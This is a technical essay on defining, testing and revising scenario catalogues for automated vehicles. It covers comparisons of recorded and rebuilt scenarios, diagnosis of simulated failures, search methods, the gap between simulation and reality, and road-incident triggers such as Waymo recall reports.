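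People often settle the boundaries between categories by discussion. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how automated vehicles can explain their actions, describes such a process for a taxonomy of driving scenarios. The team began with published frameworks. A transport researcher compared the list of categories with a wide range of dash-cam recordings and with over ten years of driving experience. The team then revised the definitions, boundaries and hierarchy in several rounds. It writes the successive versions as *T*<sup>(0)</sup>, *T*<sup>(1)</sup> and so on, each a finite set of labels with their definitions.

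Discussion is a reasonable way to arrive at clear labels. But whether a definition omits something that would change how a particular car performs depends on the car's software, so a team needs to run the software to find out.

### Comparing a recorded scenario with its simplified version

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes a direct test of a scenario definition. The tester simulates the system in a scenario *S* recorded in real traffic. The outcome *R*(*S*) is 1 if the system fails a chosen criterion and 0 if it passes. The tester then rebuilds the scenario from only the parameters in the catalogue and simulates the system in this version, *S*′, to get *R*(*S*′). If the outcomes differ, the definition leaves out something that affects whether the system passes.

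For example, suppose a car cuts in and then brakes. If the catalogue describes cut-ins only by the initial speeds, the car in the rebuilt scenario cuts in and continues at a steady speed. A system that hits the car in the original scenario may avoid it in the rebuilt one, so that *R*(*S*) = 1 and *R*(*S*′) = 0. This is a false negative, a real failure that the catalogue would miss. In a false positive, the system fails only in the rebuilt scenario.

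Over many recordings, recall is the share of failures in the recorded scenarios that also occur in the rebuilt ones. Precision is the share of failures in the rebuilt scenarios that also occur in the recorded ones. De Gelder and Op den Camp combine them into the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose a system fails in 100 recorded scenarios and 80 rebuilt ones, and 60 of the failures coincide. Recall is 0.60, precision is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

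De Gelder and Op den Camp applied the test to UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rules for automated lane keeping. The regulation compares a system with a simulated skilled driver in three types of scenario: a vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one (a cut-out), or the vehicle ahead slows down. It gives parameters for each type but no reasons for choosing them. They took their recordings from highD, a set of drone videos from six places on German motorways, and treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the one under test.

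| Scenario | Found | Kept | Reason for keeping | Simulations per driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 2,992 | 362 | Incoming vehicle below 95% of the tested vehicle's speed, and less than 2 s ahead | 3,620 |
| Cut-out | 3,069 | 819 | Vehicle revealed is slower than the tested one | 8,190 |
| Vehicle ahead slows | 20,351 | 482 | Deceleration above 2 m/s² | 4,820 |

The original traffic contained no collisions or near-collisions. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore simulated every scenario ten times, reducing the initial gap between the vehicles from 2 seconds to 0.2 in steps of 0.2. They used four driver models, two that react late and two that anticipate danger earlier. The three criteria were no collision, a time to collision that stays above one second, and a "brake threat number" that stays below 0.8. A brake threat number above 1 means that braking can no longer prevent the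 crash. They tried seven sets of parameters for cut-ins, seven for cut-outs and five for vehicles slowing ahead.

The regulation's description of a cut-in assumes that the incoming vehicle keeps a constant speed along the road. The F1 score improved when de Gelder and Op den Camp added that vehicle's average acceleration or braking as a parameter. When they made the lane change instantaneous, most scores fell sharply. The tested vehicle had less time to react, so it failed rebuilt versions of scenarios that it had passed as recorded.

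An instant lane change had the opposite effect in cut-outs. For the two models that anticipate danger, the version with constant speeds and an instant lane change scored close to zero because it missed most of the failures. The slower vehicle probably came into view sooner, which gave the model more time. So a team can't assume that a simplification always makes a test harder, or always easier.

For a vehicle slowing ahead, the regulation's parameters are the initial speed, the final speed and the average deceleration. This description generally performed poorly, mainly because it missed failures. It may have missed them because a driver who brakes lightly and then hard can have the same average deceleration as one who brakes steadily. The best scores came from five parameters fitted by singular value decomposition, which approximates each recorded speed curve as a weighted mix of a few typical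 curves. The parameters are the weights, which retain more of the recording than the regulation's parameters do, but safety experts would find "average deceleration" much easier to question than the weight of the third curve.

Some of the scores are less informative than they appear. Every description of a slowing vehicle had a perfect F1 score for one driver model on the time-to-collision and braking criteria, but that model failed 4,819 of the 4,820 simulations of the recorded scenarios. When almost everything fails, any description will agree with the recording. For cut-outs, failures can be too rare. One of the anticipating models had only 21 collisions in 8,190 runs, so a few disagreements could change its score considerably.

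The experiment also showed that a catalogue with time to collision as its only pass criterion would record some collisions as passes. In cut-ins, the regulation's "careful and competent" driver model had 538 collisions but only 457 failures on time to collision. Some incoming vehicles hit the tested one from the side without ever being in front of it, so the simulation never calculated a time to collision for them.

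The comparison can detect only what a definition loses from the recording. If a drone video has no information about the grip of the road, *S* and *S*′ both lack it and the outcomes match. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that more detailed simulators, such as those that model rain, will probably need more parameters. A replayed recording also becomes unrealistic when the tested vehicle behaves differently from the original. Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024) describe a scenario database at RWTH Aachen University in *scenario.center*. They explain that if the tested vehicle brakes where the original did not, the vehicle behind may run into it. They offer a version in which a driver model takes over the other vehicle when such a conflict arises.

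Despite these limits, the test is useful because it gives a team evidence about a definition that would otherwise depend on opinion. The best description varied with the driver model and the criterion, so a team should repeat the comparison after a significant software change. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify their parameters. They don't recommend adding parameters just to maximise F1, because more parameters make distributions harder to estimate and the range of possible values harder to cover.

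### One split, followed through the safety case

Suppose a team splits "person in the path" into adults and children for a robot that moves around a building. The first consequence is a new set of hazardous scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues write these in a fixed form: an operating scenario, one or more states of the environment, and a decision by the machine. One of theirs has a robot following a planned path, with a static object in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. After the split, a new one could read:

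- **Operating scenario:** the robot is following a planned path.
- **Environment state:** a small child is standing in the path and the floor is wet.
- **Decision:** the robot continues on the path at reduced speed.

The hazard definition leaves out the robot's belief that the child is an adult, because Hawkins and colleagues treat beliefs as possible causes of the hazard. They rate slowing down without changing course as a collision of reduced severity, a rating that should be checked after the split. A robot travelling at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in 25 cm. If the wet floor halves its deceleration, it needs 50 cm, and it would still be moving at about 0.45 m/s when it reached a child 40 cm away.

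The team then has to write a requirement. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a structured syntax that separates the state, the trigger and the response, for example: "While the robot is moving, when a person is within 2 m, the robot shall travel no faster than 0.3 m/s." This requirement describes behaviour that an observer could see and does not mention brakes or cameras. Requirements for individual components come at the next level of the design, where the sensors must detect somebody 80 cm tall at that distance, the software must command the lower speed in time, and the wheels must slow the robot to that speed on a wet floor.

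Hawkins and colleagues want a record that these lower requirements derive from the one above, and also an explanation of why they are sufficient. Here the team could add up the times for detection, decision and braking and show that the robot slows down before it covers the distance. If engineers later replace the camera, they can see which part of that calculation to redo.

Next, the team has to decide which old tests are still valid. *Automating System Test Case Classification and Prioritization for Use Case-Driven Testing* (2019) describes a scheme from ordinary software engineering for families of related products. The scheme compares the old and new use cases, sorts the existing tests into obsolete, retestable and reusable, and then identifies new scenarios that have no test. Engineers must modify obsolete tests and rerun retestable ones. For the robot, a test that requires it to pass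 an adult at 0.8 m/s is obsolete, a test in which it stops for an adult is retestable, and one in which it calls the lift may be reusable.

The last of these groups shrinks if the team has retrained a neural network to detect small children. Retraining can also change how the network responds to boxes and chairs, and nobody can tell from the use cases which detections have changed, so the safe course is to repeat every test that relies on the network. The team also needs new tests, because Hawkins and colleagues ask for a verification plan that justifies its coverage of the requirements, the features of the ODM and their combinations, the operating scenarios and the rare events.

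The revision finally reaches the argument about the operating context. In the template from Hawkins and colleagues, the top claim is that this context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. Below it are claims about the ODM and about the scenarios, and the split affects them differently:

| Claim | Evidence | Effect of the split |
|---|---|---|
| The ODM includes every element that may affect safe operation | ODM validation report | Little, since people were already in it |
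| The ODM describes this element in appropriate detail | The ODM itself | The old description of "people" no longer supports the claim |
| The relevant operating scenarios are completely and correctly identified | Scenario validation report | The team must review the new entries and reissue the report |

The template requires a separate claim about detail for every relevant element of the ODM, but it has no equivalent for scenario parameters. If a catalogue misses collisions because it describes cut-ins with a constant speed, the only place to address this is under the word "correctly" in the last claim. The scenario validation report would be a sensible place for the results of comparing *R*(*S*) with *R*(*S*′). It would also include the expert reviews and field-data checks that Hawkins and colleagues already recommend, along with simulations that show reviewers what each scenario looks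 like.

Finding a missing scenario also means that the previous version's claim of completeness was false. The new report should therefore explain how the team found the scenario and why the earlier reviewers missed it. If the reviewers overlooked children because they all worked in the building and had never seen a child there, they may have overlooked other visitors too.

### Versions and shared parts

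A test result is evidence only about the version of the scenario that the team ran. Regulators have reason to examine the history of these versions. UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems covering the full life cycle of an automated driving system, as UN News (2026) reports. At a UN session that March, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An auditor who follows that approach will want to know why a catalogue entry changed as well as whether the car passed the test.

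Standard file formats make it easier to keep a history of changes to a scenario catalogue. *BA-TRACE* (2026) describes a platform for evaluating vehicle software, with test cases written in the ASAM OpenSCENARIO format. The format can reliably reproduce a pedestrian who darts out at a precise moment, which random traffic cannot, and it avoids tying the tests to one simulator, as simulator-specific scripts do. Developers can store OpenSCENARIO files in an ordinary version-control system, which records who changed each line and when.

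Shared parts make a catalogue's history harder to follow. *Modular2Simple* (Khriapov, Drif and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds complex scenarios by referring to simpler ones. Its demonstration library has 31 scenarios with various combinations of pedestrians and cars, all of which take their behaviour from two simple files. This reduces the library from 21,243 lines to about 10,800. If the developer corrects how a pedestrian walks in one of the shared files, every scenario that uses that file changes too.

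Changing a shared file invalidates some old results even though the scenarios that use it look the same. An entry called "pedestrian crosses, car behind" can keep its name and text while its pedestrian behaves differently. When a scenario doesn't set a parameter, the tool takes the default from the shared file, so changing a default affects every entry that relied on it. The tool can convert a modular scenario into a single complete file, which a team could store with each test result. The team should also record the simulator's version, since Khriapov and colleagues say the CARLA simulator does not support every feature of OpenSCENARIO.

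Assumptions need the same treatment as parameters. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy advises developers to include them in the scenario definition and says they may need monitoring throughout the machine's life. If the entry for the office robot includes the assumption "no unaccompanied children", and a nursery later opens in the building, the person who approves the nursery needs a way to find out about the entry.

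### Shared scenario databases

A single company rarely has enough recordings to estimate how people behave in every category, so several organisations maintain databases of scenarios. Schuldes and colleagues describe one that first converts recordings from different sources into a common format. Algorithms then divide each drive into sections by road layout and identify events and interactions between pairs of road users. The database stores individual recorded scenarios along with parameter ranges and distributions, and exports scenarios to simulators in the OpenSCENARIO format.

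Automatic detection saves considerable work when definitions change. If a team revises the rule for what counts as a cut-in, it can apply the new rule to all the stored recordings, whereas people labelling by hand would have to start again. Users can also search for sequences of events. A team that has just learned about pedestrians who turn back could look for recordings in which somebody steps off a kerb and then returns to it, provided the database detects both events.

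Schuldes and colleagues distinguish attributes, which mainly help people find scenarios, from parameters, which generate new ones. Parameters should be independent of one another or have well-defined relationships. This suggests a cautious way to introduce a distinction such as child or adult. The team can first add it as an attribute and compare the child and adult scenarios. If they differ in a way that matters, the team can then add height or walking speed as a parameter.

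Whether data from similar entries can be combined depends on how a database stores them. In a 2024 comparison with their own database, Schuldes and colleagues wrote that a rival, SafetyPool, could not combine the distributions of two logical scenarios of the same type, such as two left turns. They built their database to provide a common set of parameters, which they consider important for arguments about coverage. SafetyPool's limitation may no longer apply.

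European projects are now connecting such databases. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a "federation layer" from a project called SUNRISE that lets users search several databases from one place, even if their formats differ. A successor project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios represent and cover an ODD. The databases change continually, so the same search can return 4,000 scenarios in March and 4,600 in September. SYNERGIES is therefore developing tools that document each search and its results in enough detail to reconstruct it later.

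Op den Camp and de Gelder want the safety case to contain a matrix of tests for each specific requirement and an account of how the manufacturer compiled it. They also ask for evidence that the database and the selection tools are valid. Without the manufacturer's account, an authority could see that a car passed every test but not whether the manufacturer had left out the difficult ones.

All this requires common definitions. TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) presents an international standard for categorising scenarios. One person quoted in it says shared definitions would also help teams within a single manufacturer, where different people handle data, simulation and the safety argument. There is still no full agreement, even on what counts as a scenario. Labels also differ, so a search for "child" will miss relevant recordings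 in a database that labels everyone on foot as "pedestrian" and stores only their height.

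## How simulation results change scenario definitions

Once a catalogue entry has parameters and ranges, a team can simulate it with different values from those ranges to find where the outcome changes from safe to unsafe. Someone then has to determine the cause of each failure, because only some causes call for a change to the catalogue. A simulated crash may result from a fault in the car, a poor description of the scenario, a situation in which no car could avoid crashing, or an error in the simulator.

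### A cut-in with numbers

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests a cut-in with four parameters: the speed of the tested car, the distance at which the other vehicle starts to change lanes, the duration of the lane change, and the difference in speed. A run fails if the time to collision drops below 0.5 seconds. The example here is simpler so that the arithmetic can be done by hand, and all its numbers are illustrative.

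The tested car drives at 30 m/s. A slower vehicle enters its lane instantly, at a distance *g* ahead, and keeps a steady speed. The difference in speed, *d*, can be anything from 0 to 18 m/s, and the gap anything from 5 to 50 m. The tested car takes 1 second to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² without changing lanes. It loses *d* metres of the gap while it reacts and another *d*²/12 while it brakes, so it avoids a collision if

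*g* > *d* + *d*²/12

The minimum safe distance is 9 m at a speed difference of 6 m/s, 24 m at 12 m/s and 45 m at 18 m/s. The curve through these points separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

Real driving software has no such formula, so the team has to find the boundary by trial. At a speed difference of 12 m/s, the car is safe with a gap of 30 m and crashes with 20 m. The team then halves the interval with each run and finds that 25 m is safe but 22.5 m and 23.75 m are not. After five runs, the team knows that the boundary lies between 23.75 and 25 m.

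### Four explanations for a failure

Suppose a run with a speed difference of 12 m/s and a gap of 30 m ends in a crash, although the car should have had 6 m to spare.

The log shows that the car took 1.6 seconds to react because its software waited for extra camera images before accepting that a vehicle was there. As a result, the car needed 31.2 m to stop. Engineers have to correct the software, but the scenario definition stays the same because it was good enough to expose the fault. The team should keep these values as a regression test and repeat it after every software change.

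**A missing or wrong parameter.** The log shows instead that the other vehicle braked as soon as it had moved over. The definition doesn't mention braking, which changes the required gap considerably:

| Braking of the other vehicle | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 24 m |
| 2 m/s² | 37.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 64.5 m |

The team should add braking as a parameter, which affects the rest of the entry. The gap range ends at 50 m, which is now too short, and the tested car's own speed now matters as well as the speed difference between the vehicles. At 40 m/s, with the other vehicle still 12 m/s slower and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs a gap of about 75 m.

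**An unrealistic or unavoidable case.** Now suppose the crash happened with a gap of only 8 m. The gap closes in 0.67 seconds, before the car has reacted, and even a car that reacted instantly would need 12 m. If the test generator placed the vehicle where no driver could have steered it, the team should add a condition that excludes such combinations. If people do cut in like this, the entry should stay, but "no collision" is the wrong pass criterion. A better one might require the car to brake as early as it can to reduce the impact speed.

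How much a car should handle is partly a matter of judgement. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, argue that an automated car should tolerate some misbehaviour by others. If it can't, the car is at fault, but worse misbehaviour takes it outside its ODD. They concede that this boundary may be vague, because they know of no method that defines an ODD completely. A simulated skilled driver, such as the one in UN Regulation 157, at least gives the team a consistent reference for that judgement.

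The simulated tyres allow braking at only 3.8 m/s², while the real car manages 6 m/s² on a dry track. At the lower rate, the simulated car needs 30.9 m to stop. This result is an artefact of the simulator, so the scenario catalogue should not change. The team has to correct the tyre model and rerun the tests that used it.

| Explanation | How to check | Change to the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the system | Compare the log with the requirements | None; keep the values as a regression test |
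| Missing or wrong parameter | Look for runs with the same listed values and different outcomes | Add or correct the parameter, then review the ranges |
| Unrealistic or unavoidable case | Compare with recordings and with a reference driver | Exclude impossible cases; change the criterion for real ones |
| Simulator artefact | Repeat the run, use a second simulator, test on a track | None; correct the simulator |

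Repeating the run is the easiest check, so it makes sense to do it first. A crash can also have more than one cause. A car that reacts in 1.4 seconds still stops in time if it brakes at 6 m/s², and so does a car that reacts in 1 second but brakes at only 5 m/s². With both the slow reaction and the weaker braking, the car needs 31.2 m to stop and crashes. A team that stops at the first explanation would correct the tyre model, see the crash disappear, and leave the slow reaction in the car.

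### What each search method can teach about a definition

The simplest method is random sampling. If the team draws both values uniformly from their ranges, about 30% of the cut-ins end in a crash. This is not an estimate of risk, because few drivers move over at a speed difference of 18 m/s. But uniform sampling doesn't favour any region, so it gives a fair picture of where the failures lie. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports results from 1,294 sampled versions of a scenario in which a car turns right and meets a pedestrian who hesitates halfway across. In 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. Most of these runs formed one cluster, but others lay well away from it. A few hand-picked tests could not have revealed this pattern.

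Combinatorial sampling takes a few values from each parameter's range and tests every combination of a chosen size, such as every pair. Four parameters with five values each have 625 full combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests include every possible pair of values. Testing pairs efficiently finds values that are dangerous only together, such as a small gap and a large speed difference. It can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a moderate gap, a braking vehicle and a wet road.

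Optimisation uses each result to choose the next test. In the cut-in experiments of Sorokin and colleagues, a genetic algorithm kept a population of 15 scenarios, selected the more dangerous ones, mixed their parameter values and altered some at random. Using only a detailed simulator, it found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests. This number does not measure how often cars fail in traffic, because the algorithm was searching for failures. The parameter values at which failures occur are more useful for revising the scenario definition. If they cluster near the edge of a range, the range is probably too narrow, and somebody should check why the limit was set there.

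Importance sampling also tests dangerous values more often than they occur, but then corrects for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a scenario in traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimated probability of failure over *N* runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the team makes half of its 1,000 test runs dangerous ones. Each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 200 of them fail and no others do, the estimate is 0.0004, or four failures per 10,000 cut-ins. If dangerous cut-ins are really three times as common, the true figure is three times as high. The weights therefore tell the team which part of the distribution most needs better data.

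Surrogate models are fast approximations of a simulator, trained on simulated runs to predict the outcomes of new ones. A team can query a surrogate thousands of times to draw the boundary or check whether a parameter affects it. If two runs with nearly the same parameter values have very different outcomes and the surrogate can't fit both, the cause may be a sharp boundary, randomness in the simulator, or a parameter missing from the scenario definition.

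However, the predictions can mislead the search. Sorokin and colleagues compared a search guided by a surrogate, which predicted how dangerous each scenario was, with one that used only the detailed simulator. The surrogate-guided search found more failures with a crossing pedestrian (164 against 76 on average) but fewer with a cut-in (88 against 129). Their own method has an easier prediction to learn. It predicts whether a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one would give the same verdict, and uses the fast one only when they are likely to agree. This method found an average of 247 failures with the pedestrian and 177 with the cut-in.

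As with the pedestrian crossing, none of these methods can find a parameter that the definition lacks. If the other vehicle holds its speed in every run, the team will not learn that the required gap can grow from 24 m to 64.5 m when that vehicle brakes. Comparing a recorded scenario with its simplified version can reveal the omission. So can a simulator in which other drivers do more than the definition prescribes, because runs with the same listed values will then sometimes have different outcomes.

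### LAST-V2X: changing the values, then the description

*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) automates both searching within a scenario and revising its description. It tests safety functions that depend on V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") radio messages from traffic lights and other vehicles. The aim is to find situations in which late, missing or false messages cause an accident.

An engineer describes a situation in ordinary language, and GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, turns the description into a structured specification. Fixed rules then check whether the test could work before CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs it. For example, a forward collision warning tolerates information up to 0.3 seconds old. Vehicles broadcast ten messages a second, and each takes about 0.01 seconds to arrive. Losing *k* messages in a row makes the information at least 0.1*k* + 0.01 seconds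 old, so the test has to drop three in a row to guarantee exceeding the limit. If the engineer asked for only one dropped message, the program sends the specification back with a suggested correction.

A crash that follows a false message may have another cause, so the program also simulates a copy of the tested car with the same route, controller and traffic. The copy receives the true state of the world instead of the messages. The program attributes a failure to communication only if the tested car violates the safety criterion and the copy does not. If both violate it, the traffic situation itself was too dangerous.

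This rule removes many false leads. Of 112 scenes that Wu and colleagues ran in CARLA, 60 contained at least one decision based on wrong information, but only one met the rule. The comparison also excludes the unavoidable cases, because the twin came through the same traffic safely. It's less help with simulator artefacts, because both cars run in the same simulator. The other vehicles can't detect the twin and react only to the car that relies on messages, so in some scenes the twin may be safe only because no other vehicle responded to it.

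If the first run produces no admitted failure, the inner search can vary the type, strength and timing of the fault, the distances and speeds of vehicles, and the share of vehicles with radios, all within fixed limits. The safety function, the tested car's manoeuvre, the list of vehicles and the type of road stay the same. The search builds new variants mainly from near misses, giving each run a weight of 1/(0.5 + *m*), where *m* measures how far the run was from failing. If *m* is the smallest distance between two vehicles in metres, a run has a weight of 1 when that distance is 0.5 m and 0.05 when it is 19.5 m.

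The outer loop handles tests that cannot be fixed by changing values within those limits. The language model receives a summary of the run, including both cars' outcomes and when the information was wrong, and rewrites the engineer's description. The new description must pass all the same checks. In one test, the signal from a traffic light froze, but only after the car had decided to stop. The model identified the poor timing and extended the freeze to cover that decision. In the new run, the car entered the junction on red while its twin stopped.

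In terms of a catalogue, the inner search mostly finds new concrete scenarios, while the outer loop can produce a new functional scenario. Wu and colleagues applied both separately to the tests that had produced no admitted failure:

| Stage | Admitted failures, out of 50 descriptions |
|---|---|
| First run, no refinement | 7 |
| Added by the inner search | 23 |
| Added only by rewriting the description | 2 |
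| Total | 32 |

The inner search needed a median of eight runs to reach its first admitted failure and never more than 27. Rewriting rescued eight descriptions, six of which the inner search had also rescued. So in this experiment, most of the improvement came from changing values, and revising the description added little. A newer language model might do better. Results could also differ in a real project, because this set included deliberately weak or mistimed tests that engineers would probably leave out.

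The 18 descriptions that never led to an admitted failure indicate that the program doesn't force every test into a crash. It also admitted no failures in 100 scenes of ordinary traffic with healthy communication. The failures it did admit suggest that the catalogue should list missing or late messages separately from false messages that look current. Most missing or late messages did no harm, because the car could detect or tolerate them, but the false ones were more likely to change its behaviour.

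There are two reasons to be cautious about adding the failures to a catalogue. The inner search ran on a simplified substitute for CARLA. Wu and colleagues confirmed the main failure mechanisms in CARLA itself, but they have not shown that the search works equally well there. The fault strengths were also representative values, not measurements from real radio networks.

The outer loop is also limited, because the language model may describe faults only in terms of seven operations, such as dropping, delaying or freezing a message. None of them creates a message about a vehicle that never existed, so the model can't propose that scenario, however often it rewrites the text, unless a person adds an eighth operation.

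### Scenarios from language models, and checks on their realism

Other recent systems use language models to turn records of real events into scenarios. *TrafficAlign* (2026) uses a language model to describe scenarios from driving videos in words, then translates each description into a formal language and checks it for errors. It returns any errors to the language model, which corrects the scenario or writes a new one. Training driving models on the resulting scenarios reduced their average collision rate by up to 36.1%. This is good evidence that the scenarios are useful for training, but it doesn't establish how often they occur on the road, which a team would need to know before using them to estimate risk.

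*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) starts from crash reports and uses stricter checks. The researchers compare the language model's description with a reference prepared by people, and the simulated movements with the sketch in the original report. They then run the scenarios with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and judge its behaviour by California's traffic laws. The comparisons with the reference and the sketch matter most for a catalogue, because a language model can produce a plausible crash that differs from the one in the report.

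Automatic comparison can miss differences that the compared features don't cover. *From Dashcam Videos to Driving Simulations* (Miao, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system in which a model wrote a simulation script from a video of a crash. A second model estimated the probability that each of ten features, such as a vehicle cutting in, appeared in the original video and in the simulated one. If the estimates differed by more than 0.2, or 0.3 for weather and type of road, the first model received a correction and tried again. In one video, an animal ran into the road. CARLA had no model of an animal, so the simulation used a pedestrian. None of the ten features distinguishes an animal from a person, so a matching score would not reveal the substitution. If the catalogue recorded this simulation as a test of "animal crosses the road", the entry would be wrong.

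Some researchers use language models to judge whether scenarios are realistic. Wu, Lu and Arrieta (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, altered driving scenarios and used several models to judge whether the altered versions were realistic. Some models' judgements were more robust than others. A team that filters its scenarios with such a model should test the model first, because an unreliable one could remove the rare cases the team is looking for.

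A more direct check is to compare generated crashes with real ones. In real crashes, vehicles brake increasingly hard as the impact approaches, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026). The generators LD-scene and Strive instead produced vehicles that mostly kept accelerating into the tested car. A car that fails in these scenarios may have no fault that matters in traffic, where the other driver would usually try to avoid the crash too.

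In the cut-in scenarios generated by *AuthSim* (2025), the average distance at which the vehicle cuts in was 56% longer than with a generator guided by time to collision, and the average time from cut-in to collision was 53% longer. This gives the tested car more chance to react, so its failures are more likely to reveal something about its software. The longer distances are not necessarily more realistic, because some drivers do cut in at 8 m, and the team can learn how many only from recordings.

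Generated scenarios can look realistic and still contain movements that no vehicle could make. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most evaluations measure how closely the generated scenarios resemble the training data, which doesn't establish that a vehicle could follow the paths in them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that every earlier review it examined described validation as a major challenge and noted the lack of standard measures of quality.

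### How far to trust the simulator

A realistic scenario can still give the wrong result if the simulator is inaccurate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false alarms, which are failures that occur only in simulation, from false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but fails on the road. False alarms waste engineers' time and can add misleading entries to a scenario catalogue. False confidence is more dangerous because the team has no failure to investigate.

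Simulators often disagree with one another. In the SimFusion experiments, Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in a simple and a detailed simulator. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, and nearly all the matches were passes. They also ran six campaigns of about 600 tests each to search for dangerous cut-ins in the simple simulator alone, and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. A team with only the simple simulator could easily have concluded that its scenario ranges contained no dangerous cut-ins.

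Requiring two simulators to agree removes some simulation artefacts. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which lane-keeping software fails. The share of failures that did not depend on the choice of simulator was 47% when they searched with one simulator and 70% when they searched with two together. But two simulators can have the same error, so their agreement does not show that a real car would fail.

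Measuring the gap between simulation and reality requires driving a real vehicle. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes a small car and a matching simulation built for testing driving systems. The tests covered an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera images into steering, and a modular one, which detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They also included mixed reality, in which the physical car drives with simulated objects added to its real sensor data.

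| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation was wrong in both directions on the same course. To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles, and it then completed all eight real-world runs. The failures had come from perception, which the simulation had made too easy. The twin in LAST-V2X provides the same kind of comparison, and a team could use this method to investigate a failed cut-in. Errors this large are hard to dismiss as chance, even with so few runs, but a model car in a laboratory operates in very different conditions from a car on a motorway.

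Full-size cars show a similar gap. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* reports track tests in California of seven of its simulated scenarios, with a dummy as the hesitating pedestrian. Two scenarios had been unsafe in simulation, and five of their eight runs on the track were unsafe, including one collision. Of 15 runs of the scenarios that had been safe in simulation, 14 were safe. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which tests to run, but it predicted distances poorly. In one scenario, it predicted a minimum distance of 5.85 m between the car and the pedestrian, but the car came within 1.94 m. In another, the minimum distance varied between about 3 and 14 m over five track runs with the same settings.

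Parameter values need the same caution. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a rain machine's intensity setting doesn't describe the rain a sensor encounters. The simulated rain also has to resemble real rain in drop size, drop speed and how evenly it falls. Otherwise, an entry such as "the camera fails above 20 mm an hour" describes only the machine's setting, and nobody can compare it with a weather record.

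These gaps limit what a team should write back into its catalogue. A simulated failure is enough reason to add a scenario or parameter for investigation, and the new entry should record the simulator and its version. Ranges and distributions should come from measurements of real traffic. A boundary found by a search, such as 24 m in the cut-in example, belongs in the test record for that version of the car, because it will change when the software changes. A team should not delete an entry or narrow a range just because the system passed every simulated test, since a simulator that misses real failures would produce the same result.

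Track tests can also change a definition for practical reasons. In the Californian tests, the researchers wanted the pedestrian to set off when the car reached a certain distance. The equipment that pulled the dummy couldn't do this, so they redefined the scenario with a time delay from the moment the car started moving. They also left out some unsafe simulated runs with long delays, which were harder to reproduce with the equipment. A catalogue should record such changes and their reasons, or later readers may assume that the delay describes how pedestrians behave.

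## How road tests and service records change scenario definitions

Engineers control what a dummy pedestrian does on a test track, but they don't control real pedestrians on a public road, so road tests and daily service can reveal parameters, and whole categories of scenario, that no one thought to simulate. Someone then has to turn evidence such as a dented bumper or a traffic ticket into a definition that a simulator can run, or establish that the catalogue already contains the scenario.

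### From an incident to an entry

Engineers need a reason to examine one recording among millions, and a collision is the obvious one. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, told regulators about nine further collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between February and December 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E034*. Waymo had already identified such barriers as a weakness in its own reviews and was changing the software when the agency began its examination. Identifying a scenario makes a car safer only after the car receives new software, and the improved version, released in November 2024, did not reach the whole fleet until late December.

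Police citations are also triggers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that Waymo linked 12 citations to its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses. Other triggers include a passenger's complaint, a car's request for help from remote staff, and an unusual log, such as one that shows hard braking but no obstacle.

During road tests, the most useful trigger for saving a recording may be a trained driver taking over when something looks wrong. A company loses this trigger when it removes the driver, just as the vehicle starts to encounter a wider range of conditions. It then depends more on automatic rules, which can miss important events. For example, a rule that saves the recording whenever the car brakes harder than a set value misses cases where the car should have braked but didn't.

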